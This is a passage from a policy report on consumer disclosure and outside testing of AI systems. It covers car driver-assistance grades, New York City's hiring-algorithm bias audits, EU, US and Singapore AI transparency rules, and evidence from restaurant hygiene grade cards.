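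A single grade is easy to use but leaves out a lot. General Motors' system was the only one to meet all the requirements for emergencies, yet its overall grade was marginal. One weakness was that it could change lanes without input from the driver. IIHS also publishes the results behind the grade, so a buyer who cares most about emergencies can look them up.

Euro NCAP, a European car safety programme, introduced its own driver-assistance grades in 2020. Each car gets one score for how well it assists the driver and another for how well it keeps the driver engaged. The grade combines the lower of these two scores with a third score for safety in an emergency. Tesla's Model 3 did very well on assistance but scored only 36 out of 100 for driver engagement, partly because Tesla called the system "Autopilot". Its grade was therefore "Moderate". Under this rule, a carmaker can't make up for poor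 driver engagement with better steering. A grade for the bank's chatbot could work the same way, so that fluent answers would not make up for getting fees wrong.

Some manufacturers were already changing their systems when IIHS published its first driver-assistance ratings, which makes the effect of those ratings hard to see. The two Tesla systems ran software that predated a December 2023 recall. The effect of a bad grade is clearer in a crash test. IIHS (2026) reported that Nissan changed the rear seat belts in its Kicks after the car received a poor rating for protecting passengers in the back. Cars built after June 2026 earned a good rating, and only those cars qualify for an IIHS safety award. A buyer of a used Kicks therefore has to check its build date to know which rating applies.

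IIHS can publish its test method, including the score weights in *Partial Driving Automation Safeguards* (2024), without making the test much easier to cheat. A carmaker that redesigns its system to warn distracted drivers within ten seconds has done what IIHS wanted. A testing body for chatbots could also publish its scoring rules, but not its full list of questions, because they could end up in a model's training data.

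Even good grades would not prove that driver assistance prevents crashes. IIHS found little evidence that it makes driving safer, and crash reports are a better way than grades to check whether it does.

### Obstacles and protection for testers

Testing a chatbot costs much less than buying a fleet of cars, but marking its answers can take a long time. At ten minutes each, the 2,709 answers in the broadcasters' study would take about 450 hours to mark. The results also go out of date quickly. De la Fuente and her co-authors tested GPT-5.5 in June 2026, and by November Gray Swan was publishing results for GPT-6.2. States United found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers in autumn 2025 and none a few months later. In the same study, Google's typical answer shrank from about 225 words to nine while the researchers were collecting data.

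Companies can also stop a test. Their terms of service often forbid fake accounts, automated collection of answers or attempts to get round safeguards, all of which a tester may need. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension let volunteers share the political adverts they saw. Facebook said it was protecting people's privacy, while the researchers said it was blocking scrutiny of its adverts.

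The legal risk is hard to judge in advance. The researchers in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) planned to test job websites for discrimination using fictitious profiles. A US federal court held that breaking a website's terms would not in itself be a crime under the federal computer fraud law. But other laws may apply, and a company can still close a tester's account or sue for breach of contract. A small consumer group might abandon a test because it could not afford to defend itself against even a weak lawsuit.

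*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to take legal action against researchers, or suspend their accounts, for good-faith research that follows accepted rules for reporting flaws. Because a company might define "good faith" to exclude its critics, the proposal would let trusted outsiders, such as universities, decide who qualifies for access. Suspended researchers could also appeal through an independent process.

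The main objection is that someone seeking dangerous instructions from a chatbot could claim to be testing it. Requiring outside approval would help, but it might exclude journalists and volunteers without university backing. Most consumer tests don't raise this problem, since asking a chatbot about voting deadlines or card fees is harmless. Companies could safely allow automated queries to the public product for these tests, which would also avoid disputes over the developer interface.

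A promise from the model's developer would not be enough to protect someone testing the bank's chatbot. The bank has its own terms of service and could still close the tester's account, so it would have to make the same promise.

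## Published bias audits: New York City's hiring law

An outside tester can send an employer invented applications but cannot see how its software treated the real ones. New York City makes some employers publish figures on this. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain software in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, the employer has posted a summary of the results, and candidates have been notified. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

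### What the law requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules, which appear in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The rules cover software that uses machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or classify people, but only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

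Suppose the warehouse job is in New York. The software ranked 400 applications and a recruiter read the top 30. A lawyer interviewed in *NYC AI Audit Law* (Fleischer-Black, 2023) said that software which leaves only 30 CVs for people to read is arguably making the decision alone, so the law would apply. The employer might answer that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters weigh the ranking equally with work history and references. In practice the employer makes this judgement itself, so two employers with identical software can reach opposite conclusions. One auditor told Fleischer-Black that several clients had set their audits aside once the final rules changed the definition.

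The employer hires the auditor, but the auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the software, and must not work for the employer or the software's seller or have a financial interest in either.

Auditors normally have to use historical data, records of real people the software has assessed. If too few records exist for a "statistically significant" audit, they may use test data from another source, and the summary must explain why. DCWP has not defined statistical significance and lets employers rely on the auditor's judgement, according to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law*.

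For software that selects people, the auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who go forward. The main result is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the group selected most often

If the software selects 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 20 / 30, or 0.67. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, such as for Black women. The law requires nothing on age or disability, so the warehouse applicant could not learn from even a perfect audit whether the software ranks older people lower. The ratio also doesn't account for who was qualified for the job.

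### The four-fifths rule

US employers have long compared such ratios with the *four-fifths rule*. Under this federal guideline, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact (quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). A ratio of 0.67 is below 0.8 and would warrant a closer look, but it does not prove discrimination. Chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more about one time in ten if 100 men and 100 women had applied, but almost never if 1,000 of each had.

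Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, whether 0.8 or any other figure. In one of DCWP's worked examples, software scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. According to DCWP's FAQ, the law requires no specific action in response to audit results, so an employer could publish that figure and keep using the software. Other discrimination laws still apply, and DCWP refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

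The same example shows how unstable these ratios can be. It includes only 12 Asian women, three of whom scored above the median. If a fourth had, their ratio would have risen from 0.33 to 0.44.

For scoring software, the rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for the warehouse job, and 104 men and 96 women score in the top half. The impact ratio for women is 0.92, which is close to parity. But if the recruiter reads only the top 30 applications, and those come from 24 men and six women, a woman's chance of reaching the recruiter is a quarter of a man's. Fleischer-Black reports that the auditors for Morgan Stanley and NBCUniversal followed the city's scoring formula but stated that, in their professional view, something else should have been assessed.

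### What applicants can read

The employer has to post the summary clearly on the jobs section of its website, or link to it from there. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. It must also include the date the employer began using the software, but the employer does not have to name the software. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

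Employers must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software on them. A line on the careers page or in the job advert is enough, so the warehouse applicant might never receive an individual message. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics that the software assesses, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). It must also explain how to request a different selection process, if one is available. The rules do not require employers to offer one, so the law firm overstates applicants' rights when it describes a right to "opt out".

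### How pooled data can mislead

Many employers rent the same software, and the rules let an auditor pool their data. An employer may rely on a pooled audit only if it gave the auditor its own data or has never used the software. The rules set no minimum for the employer's share of the data, and Crowell & Moring note that the pooled records need not be for the same kind of job.

Pooling can make a gap disappear. In this invented example, both employers select women at three-quarters of the rate for men.

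| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 200 of 250 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Employer B | 50 of 250 (20%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Pooled | 250 of 500 (50%) | 255 of 500 (51%) | 1.02 |

Women do worse at both employers but slightly better in the pooled figures, because most of them applied to Employer A, which selects far more of its applicants. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The published audit would show a ratio of 1 for women and 0.98 for men, and both employers could post it.

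Pooling can also create a gap. If Employer A selected 80% of each sex and Employer B selected 20%, but 100 women applied to A and 400 to B, the pooled selection rate would be 32% for women and still 50% for men. The ratio would be 0.64, although neither employer's software favoured men.

Auditors still have a good reason to pool data from several employers, because small samples are noisy. The insurer The Hartford published audits for two jobs with 140 and 136 applications, and several ratios fell below 0.8. According to its audit, such ratios "may be volatile or meaningless". NBCUniversal posted an audit of 4.1 million applications to several employers, with no ratio below 0.82. Someone applying to NBCUniversal learns a good deal about the software's average effect across those employers, but not whether it works the same way at NBCUniversal. Auditors could show this by printing each employer's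 figures next to the pooled ones.

### Why so few audits turned up

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices as job seekers would. The students searched the websites and LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 had posted both.

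The study doesn't show that more than 90% of employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the rules. It may have sent its notices by email, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply for jobs. Or it may have posted an audit where nobody could find it. Outsiders can therefore count only the employers that comply, an uncertainty that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

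Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for New York jobs. Fleischer-Black also encountered the argument that "publishing" an audit means showing it to applicants, not to the public. This is hard to reconcile with DCWP's rule, which requires the summary to be publicly available on the website.

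The students found the search slow and frustrating. They clicked through an average of 19 pages in searches that found no audit. *New Research*, by Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation that worked on the study, reports that audits turned up in places such as page footers, FAQs, drop-down menus and downloadable files. Students also mistook privacy notices, diversity statements and pay audits for bias audits. Fewer than a third of the documents they recorded as possible audits were bias audits. The researchers judged that none of the real audits explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

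The posted results looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But employers with bad results had a strong reason not to post them. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, while a poor ratio on a public website could help someone win a much larger discrimination case. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

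### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for audits from the law's first 16 months and found 116, in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

Much of the difference between this result and the nine low ratios out of 386 could come from counting audits rather than individual ratios. A full audit has about 20 ratios that could fall below 0.8. If each had a 3% chance of doing so, independently of the others, about 46% of audits would contain at least one low ratio.

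A more serious problem is that applicants often do not state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more people than had given it. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If the software selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and *x* more applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere between

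*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose the software selected 40 of 100 women and half of the men, so the published ratio is 0.8. Suppose also that there were another 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women whom the software rejected, the women's rate would be 40 / 150, or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.53. If all 50 were women whom it selected, the women's rate would be 90 / 150, or 60%, which is higher than the men's.

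On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. The researchers accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%. That still leaves a lot of uncertainty in ratios that employers publish to two or three decimal places.

Some audits contained no information about real applicants. Test data appeared in 16% of the reports, and one auditor produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores will be roughly equal across groups however biased the software is. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the same vendor, HireVue. These reports probably included results from the same underlying analyses, though readers could not easily tell. The law requires audits to include a date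 of first use, but 86% lacked one.

Companies still advertised their results. One audit based entirely on test data marked every result in green as "clear". A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", although the audit's public version apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group.

### What the city did about it

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data and the posting of results.

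Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP took the 32 names from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. These companies had already made some effort to comply. The review therefore provides little evidence about employers that had posted nothing, which may include the worst offenders.

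For those employers, DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. Complaints are a poor way to enforce a duty to give notice, since people who receive no notice may not know to complain. Even those who did know might not have reached DCWP. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline, 75% of their calls were misrouted, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

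DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including clearer complaint instructions, staff training, closer review of audits, and more use of the city's technology office. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate fully the possible violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, though their account matches DLA Piper's on the main findings.

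By August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invited people to report a missing audit, summary or notice online, which would address the Comptroller's criticism that the instructions were unclear. The page had no register of audits or list of penalties. That same month, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still said that enforcement would tighten if DCWP acted on the review.

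DCWP now has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm expects algorithmic decisions to be a priority for DCWP's commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In an autumn 2026 speech, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. A good first test of enforcement would be whether DCWP starts asking employers that have disclosed nothing what software they use.

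### Was the law worth having?

The law's defenders can point out that it created a market for independent audits, as Consumer Reports acknowledges, and led employers to publish information they had previously kept private.

Gerchick and colleagues counted only 11 auditors, three of which had produced more than half of the reports. An audit might still do some good when the employer hides it, since an employer that sees a ratio of 0.5 may change its software or press the vendor to fix it. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Wright and colleagues conclude that the law's design makes it impossible for researchers to know whether discrimination has gone up or down.

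The stronger argument for the law is that it created a public record. Researchers could expose the random scores and the repeated results only because employers had to post their audits, and DCWP and the Comptroller then used the researchers' lists. The law therefore helped outsiders check employers, though it did little for the job seekers who were supposed to read the audits. But the record is small. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. Older audits are also easy to lose, because some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

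Most of the fixes are not technically difficult. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all on one website in a standard format. Wright and colleagues recommend that such laws cover software based on what it does, such as ranking applicants. Employers could then no longer use their easiest excuse for not posting an audit, which is that they give the ranking little weight.

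A pass mark is harder to justify. It would spare applicants from judging the figures themselves, but a strict minimum ratio of 0.8 would fail some fair software when samples are small and pass some biased software when data are pooled. It would also give employers more reason to choose flattering data. The law could instead require employers to investigate a low ratio and publish an explanation.

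Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's and requires employers to tell applicants about the software, but it does not require them to audit it for bias, according to Cunningham and Witt.

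## What companies must, or are asked to, tell consumers

New York City requires employers to publish a test result. Under most other disclosure rules, companies either give test results to someone other than consumers or tell consumers something else, such as that they are talking to a machine. The main rules come from the EU's AI Act, US state laws and Singapore, whose chatbot guidelines are voluntary.

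### That AI is in use

Since 2 August 2026, companies that provide chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI. This duty is in Article 50 of the AI Act, whose current text appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies must give the notice by the user's first interaction, but can omit it if a reasonably observant person would find the use of AI obvious.

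Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* lists four duties in Article 50, including the chatbot notice. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it. Companies that use AI to recognise people's emotions, or to sort people by physical characteristics, must tell the people affected. Companies that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The same applies to AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

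Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*. According to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026), breaking the Article 50 rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The bank's customer will therefore know that she is talking to a machine. The chatbot notice does not help the man who applied for the warehouse job, because he never talks to the software that ranks him. Article 26 of the Act covers his case. It requires employers to tell people when they use a "high-risk" system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The Act's high-risk list includes hiring software, but this duty does not start until December 2027, and the article does not expressly require the employer to name the product.

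California has a narrower rule for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Since January 2026, operators have had to tell users that the companion is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user of this at least every three hours. They must also publish their procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. The law excludes chatbots that only provide customer service, so it would not cover the bank's chatbot.

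### What went into the product

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. A similar California law, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post information about their training data, including where it came from, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work, and whether they bought or licensed it.

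These summaries are public, but their most likely readers are writers, artists and researchers who want to know whose work a model learned from. The bank's customer would learn very little from them, because the answer to her question depends on the bank's price list.

### What the product can and cannot do

The AI Act requires providers to give much more detail about high-risk systems, but to deployers rather than consumers. The warehouse employer, for example, would receive instructions for use with the hiring software. According to Osborne Clarke's text, these must state the software's purpose, its tested level of accuracy and the circumstances that could lower it. "When appropriate", they must also describe how well it performs for particular groups of people. The employer might therefore learn that the software is less accurate for older applicants, but the applicants would not.

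A determined applicant may also be able to find a system's accuracy figures in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. Providers must register high-risk systems there and, under the Act's original annex, upload the instructions for use, which contain the figures written for employers. The annex doesn't require these instructions for systems used in areas such as policing and migration.

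To find them, however, the applicant would need to know which product the employer used. Public authorities have to register their use of a high-risk system, but private employers do not. A simple improvement would be to require the employer's notice to name the product and link to its database entry.

A chatbot that only answers questions about fees is not on the high-risk list, so its provider does not have to write these instructions or register it.

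### How it did in tests

Providers of high-risk systems put their test results in a technical file, which consumers have no general right to see. The Act's original annex requires the file to include signed and dated test reports and the measures of accuracy the provider used. The provider must keep the file for ten years and show it to the authorities when they ask. The authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

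They could still benefit from it indirectly. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the documents through the authority that supervises AI products. If the documents are not enough to determine whether the software discriminates, these bodies can ask the authority to organise a test. The warehouse applicant could not test the software himself, so a complaint to an equality body may help him more than reading the file would.

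The public can see the CE mark, which providers must put on high-risk systems to indicate that they comply with the Act. For hiring software, the provider normally checks compliance itself, so the mark does not mean that an outside auditor has tested the product.

California requires developers to tell the public more. Its law on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones, took effect in January 2026. When large developers release a new model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. But the law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so a developer could comply without measuring how often its model gives ordinary users wrong answers.

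### Why it decided a case

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them. The right applies only if they believe the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. On request, the deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The warehouse applicant could learn, for example, that a recruiter read only the top 30 applications and that a gap in his employment pushed him below them, but not whether the software is fair to people of his age.

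EU data protection law already gives people a related right when a decision is fully automated. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the credit agency had to explain, in terms the customer could understand, how it had used their data to reach the result, and that handing over a complicated formula would not be enough.

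Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, went further. After an unfavourable decision on a matter such as a job or a loan, the deployer would have to state the main reasons without waiting for a request. The person could then correct wrong data and, where feasible, appeal to a human.

The table shows who receives the information under each rule.

| What companies disclose | Rule | Who receives it | Status |
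|---|---|---|---|
| AI is in use | EU, Article 50 | Chatbot users | Since August 2026 |
| | EU, Article 26 | People affected by high-risk systems | From December 2027 |
| | California, companion chatbots | Users | Since January 2026 |
| Training data | EU, general-purpose models | The public | New models since August 2025 |
| | California, generative AI | The public | Since January 2026 |
| Abilities and limits | EU, instructions for use | Deployers, and the public through the database | From December 2027 |
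| | Singapore, chatbot info card | Users | Voluntary, since July 2026 |
| Test results | EU, technical file | Authorities | From December 2027 |
| | California, frontier models | The public, in summary | Since January 2026 |
| Reasons for a decision | EU, Article 86 | The affected person, on request | Probably from December 2027 |
| | Colorado, 2024 text | The affected person | Start postponed at least once |

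### Postponed and contested rules

The EU rules most useful to job applicants were due to start in August 2026. Shortly before then, lawmakers postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as robot-assisted surgical devices. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow and in setting up the national bodies that would check compliance.

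Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* records that an employer's duty to tell applicants it uses ranking software also has a grace period. It is reasonable not to punish companies for failing to meet standards that do not yet exist, but employers need no technical standard to tell applicants this, so lawmakers could have let the duty start on time. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties but depends on the same high-risk category, so applicants probably cannot rely on it before December 2027 either.

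Colorado's legislature delayed the start of its law from February to 30 June 2026. It has revisited the law so often that the 2024 text is more useful as an example of such a duty than as a guide to Colorado employers' current duties to applicants.

The federal government has also tried to override state laws. A 2025 budget bill would have discouraged states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply with California's rules unless a court or Congress decides otherwise. The order also called for a bill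 that would replace state AI laws but spare child safety laws, and that exemption might protect parts of the companion chatbot law.

### Singapore's chatbot info card

In July 2026 IMDA published its Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots, which recommend a "chatbot info card" that puts the essential facts in one place. The Straits Times reported that at the launch the minister, Josephine Teo, compared the card to a medicine label, which leaves out most of the science but tells people what the drug is for, how to take it and when not to.

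IMDA found that this information was usually scattered across terms of service, privacy policies and blog posts, and was either too technical or written as marketing. It cites the case of a man who ended up in hospital after replacing table salt with sodium bromide on a chatbot's advice as an example of the harm that can follow when people do not know a chatbot's limits. The guidelines cover chatbots for customers or the public, including general-purpose assistants, companions and specialised ones such as the bank's, but not tools that only a company's own staff use.

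The card answers four questions, which IMDA chose after interviewing local users. The examples in the table are invented.

| Question | Suggested content | What the bank might write |
|---|---|---|
| What can it be used for? | Tasks, limits, forbidden uses | "It answers questions about accounts and fees. It does not give investment advice." |
| How reliable and safe is it? | Risks, safeguards, evidence that they work, precautions | "It may quote a wrong fee. Check the price list before you pay." |
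| How does the company use and protect data? | What it collects, who sees it, whether it trains models, users' choices | "We keep chats for a year and do not train models on them." |
| How can users report a problem? | Where to report, what to report, what happens next | "Press the flag to report a wrong answer. We reply within five working days." |

The card should contain at least one "substantive disclosure" for each question, meaning a specific statement that users can act on. A statement such as "We take safety seriously" does not count. When people first open the chatbot, they should also see a short safety statement and a link to the card, which should remain easy to reach afterwards. The deployer decides everything else.

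This minimum is low. IMDA's example of a substantive disclosure about reliability is that the chatbot can make factual errors and that users should check its answers before making important decisions. A company could say this about any chatbot, whether it gets one answer in ten wrong or one in a thousand.

The guidelines suggest that deployers explain how they know their safeguards work. Deployers can describe their tests, give an assurance or report results, but they "need not publish numerical scores". They also do not have to vouch for anything they cannot verify, such as the model supplier's internal safety tests.

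IMDA hopes that the card will help people compare chatbots and hold companies to their commitments. It could work quite well for comparing how companies use data. If one bank trains models on customers' chats and another does not, a customer who dislikes the practice can choose the second. Reliability is harder to compare without numbers. It is also almost impossible to hold a bank to a commitment to "reduce errors", because nobody outside the bank knows how many errors there were to begin with.

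#### Keeping the card readable and up to date

IMDA recommends language that someone with a secondary school education can follow, and suggests checking it with a readability formula such as Flesch-Kincaid. This formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The bank's invented warning, "It may quote a wrong fee. Check the price list before you pay", has 13 words, 14 syllables and two sentences, which gives it a very easy grade of about −0.3. "We keep you safe" scores even lower, at −2.2, but contains no useful information. The formula can detect long words and sentences, but a person still has to check whether the card tells users anything.

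Deployers should publish the card by the time the chatbot is available to the public, even as a trial. IMDA lists four developments that could require an update:

- a switch to a different model that significantly changes the chatbot's reasoning or its answers on sensitive subjects
- changes to filters that make them step in much more or much less often
- new features, such as web browsing
- widespread use for a risky purpose that the deployer did not plan for

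An interface redesign, routine maintenance or a minor upgrade of the same model may not require one. But a deployer can only know that an upgrade is minor for its users by testing the chatbot again. IMDA also suggests a periodic review, for example once a year, and a date and version number on each card.

A sample card describes TalkPAL, a fictional general-purpose chatbot that writes, translates, searches the web and makes images. Its sections cover what TalkPAL does, prohibited uses, safety and reliability measures, data practices, and ways to give feedback or report a problem. The safety section has separate entries for harmful responses, younger users, high-risk questions and healthy usage, but errors in ordinary answers, which are what the bank's customer worries about, have no separate entry.

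### From promise to published card

News reports differed on what companies had promised. The Straits Times reported that Google, Meta, DBS, OCBC, Singapore Airlines and Synapxe would roll out their own cards within 12 months. According to Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026), the companies only intended to use the guidelines "as a reference" during that time. The companies' own statements fit Xinhua's account. In IMDA's *Organisation Quotes*, five of the six praise the guidelines, but none promises a card or gives a date.

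Published cards are hard to find. In September 2026, POSB's *Frequently Asked Questions* page on digibot, a chatbot from DBS and its POSB brand, listed services such as blocking a credit card but had no info card. DBS already tells digibot users that they are dealing with generative AI and offers them a human instead, according to Singapore Law Watch. The companies have until July 2027 to publish their cards.

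A card would need to improve on the terms of use for Kris, Singapore Airlines' customer chatbot. In those terms, Singapore Airlines (2025) tells customers that Kris uses generative AI, that its answers may be wrong or out of date, and that they should verify important information on the website. This would already meet IMDA's minimum for reliability. However, the terms do not list what Kris can do, and they explain how to report suspected fraud but not wrong answers.

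They state that the airline records conversations and may use them for "training, quality control and dispute handling". A customer cannot tell whether "training" refers to staff or to AI models, which a good card would clarify in one sentence.

Before the guidelines appeared, Google's information was scattered in the way IMDA describes. *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warned users that Gemini can present false information as fact and told them how to report it, but sent them to a separate privacy page for information about their data.

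### Are there good reasons to withhold test results?

Suppose the bank added this to its card: "In June we checked 500 randomly chosen answers to real customers' questions about fees, and 490 were correct." The customer would learn that the error rate on fee questions is probably between 1% and 4%. Companies and regulators offer several reasons for disclosing less.

**Trade secrets.** IMDA does not expect deployers to reveal proprietary details such as an unusual design. That is fair, because competitors could copy the design without paying for the research behind it. Training data is a harder case, since a developer's choice of sources may be part of its advantage. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued California in December 2025, arguing that the training data law would force it to give up trade secrets. But a rival bank could not build a better chatbot by knowing a test result,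 such as 490 of 500 answers correct. The bank that published the result may fear losing customers over a bad score, but customers have reason to want a score that could affect their choice of bank.

In the Austrian case, the court held that a company claiming trade secrets must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

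**Security.** A company should not publish a working method for getting another customer's details out of its chatbot, at least until it has fixed the flaw. A specific enough failure rate can also help attackers, for instance by showing that a filter rarely works in one language. Publishing an error rate for fees does not create this risk. California's frontier law deals with this well. Developers may remove sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. Singapore's guidelines do not ask deployers to say what they have left out.

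Few customers would want to read a 71-page test report. That is a good reason to give them a short card, but not to keep the report private. IMDA recommends a summary with links to more detail, so the bank could put one sentence on the card and link to the full results for journalists and consumer groups.

IMDA wants the effort of producing information to be proportionate to its usefulness. A small shop may not be able to afford to test its chatbot carefully. But a bank that follows IMDA's Starter Kit will have tested its chatbot before release, so publishing the results would cost it little.

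The bank can't confirm how the developer tested the underlying model, and it would be wrong to require it to claim that it can. But it can test its own chatbot's answers.

A better argument for withholding scores is that they may mislead, since some banks will use easier questions than others. Companies that have to publish bad results may also test less.

Both problems arise because each company decides whether and how to test. If a regulator required all banks to check a random sample of real answers by the same method, none of them could choose easy questions or avoid a bad score by not testing. Until then, a voluntary score would still help customers if the bank explained where the questions came from, how many it used and who marked the answers. They could at least see whether its chatbot had improved since last year.

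## What people do with the information

Publishing a test result on the bank chatbot's info card helps only if customers notice, understand and act on it, or if someone else acts on it for them. The best-known evidence that simple disclosure can work comes from restaurants in Los Angeles.

### The grade in the restaurant window

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a card in the window with their latest hygiene inspection grade. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but restaurants did not have to show diners the results.

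Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection records, tax records and hospital admissions before and after the introduction of restaurant hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A grade brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. The cards also raised inspection scores by about 5%. Inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie checked hospital admissions for foodborne illness and estimated that the cards had cut them by 20%.

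Nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, with officials often citing the fall in illness. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) concluded that the grades had probably not caused it. The original study used hospital data from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues obtained records going back to 1983 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California a few years before the grades arrived, and that cases were already falling across the region. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not introduced grades, they found the same apparent effect.

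In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result. They agreed that the fall in Los Angeles was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them. The outbreak is the simpler explanation, because it affected the whole region and began to fade before the grades existed.

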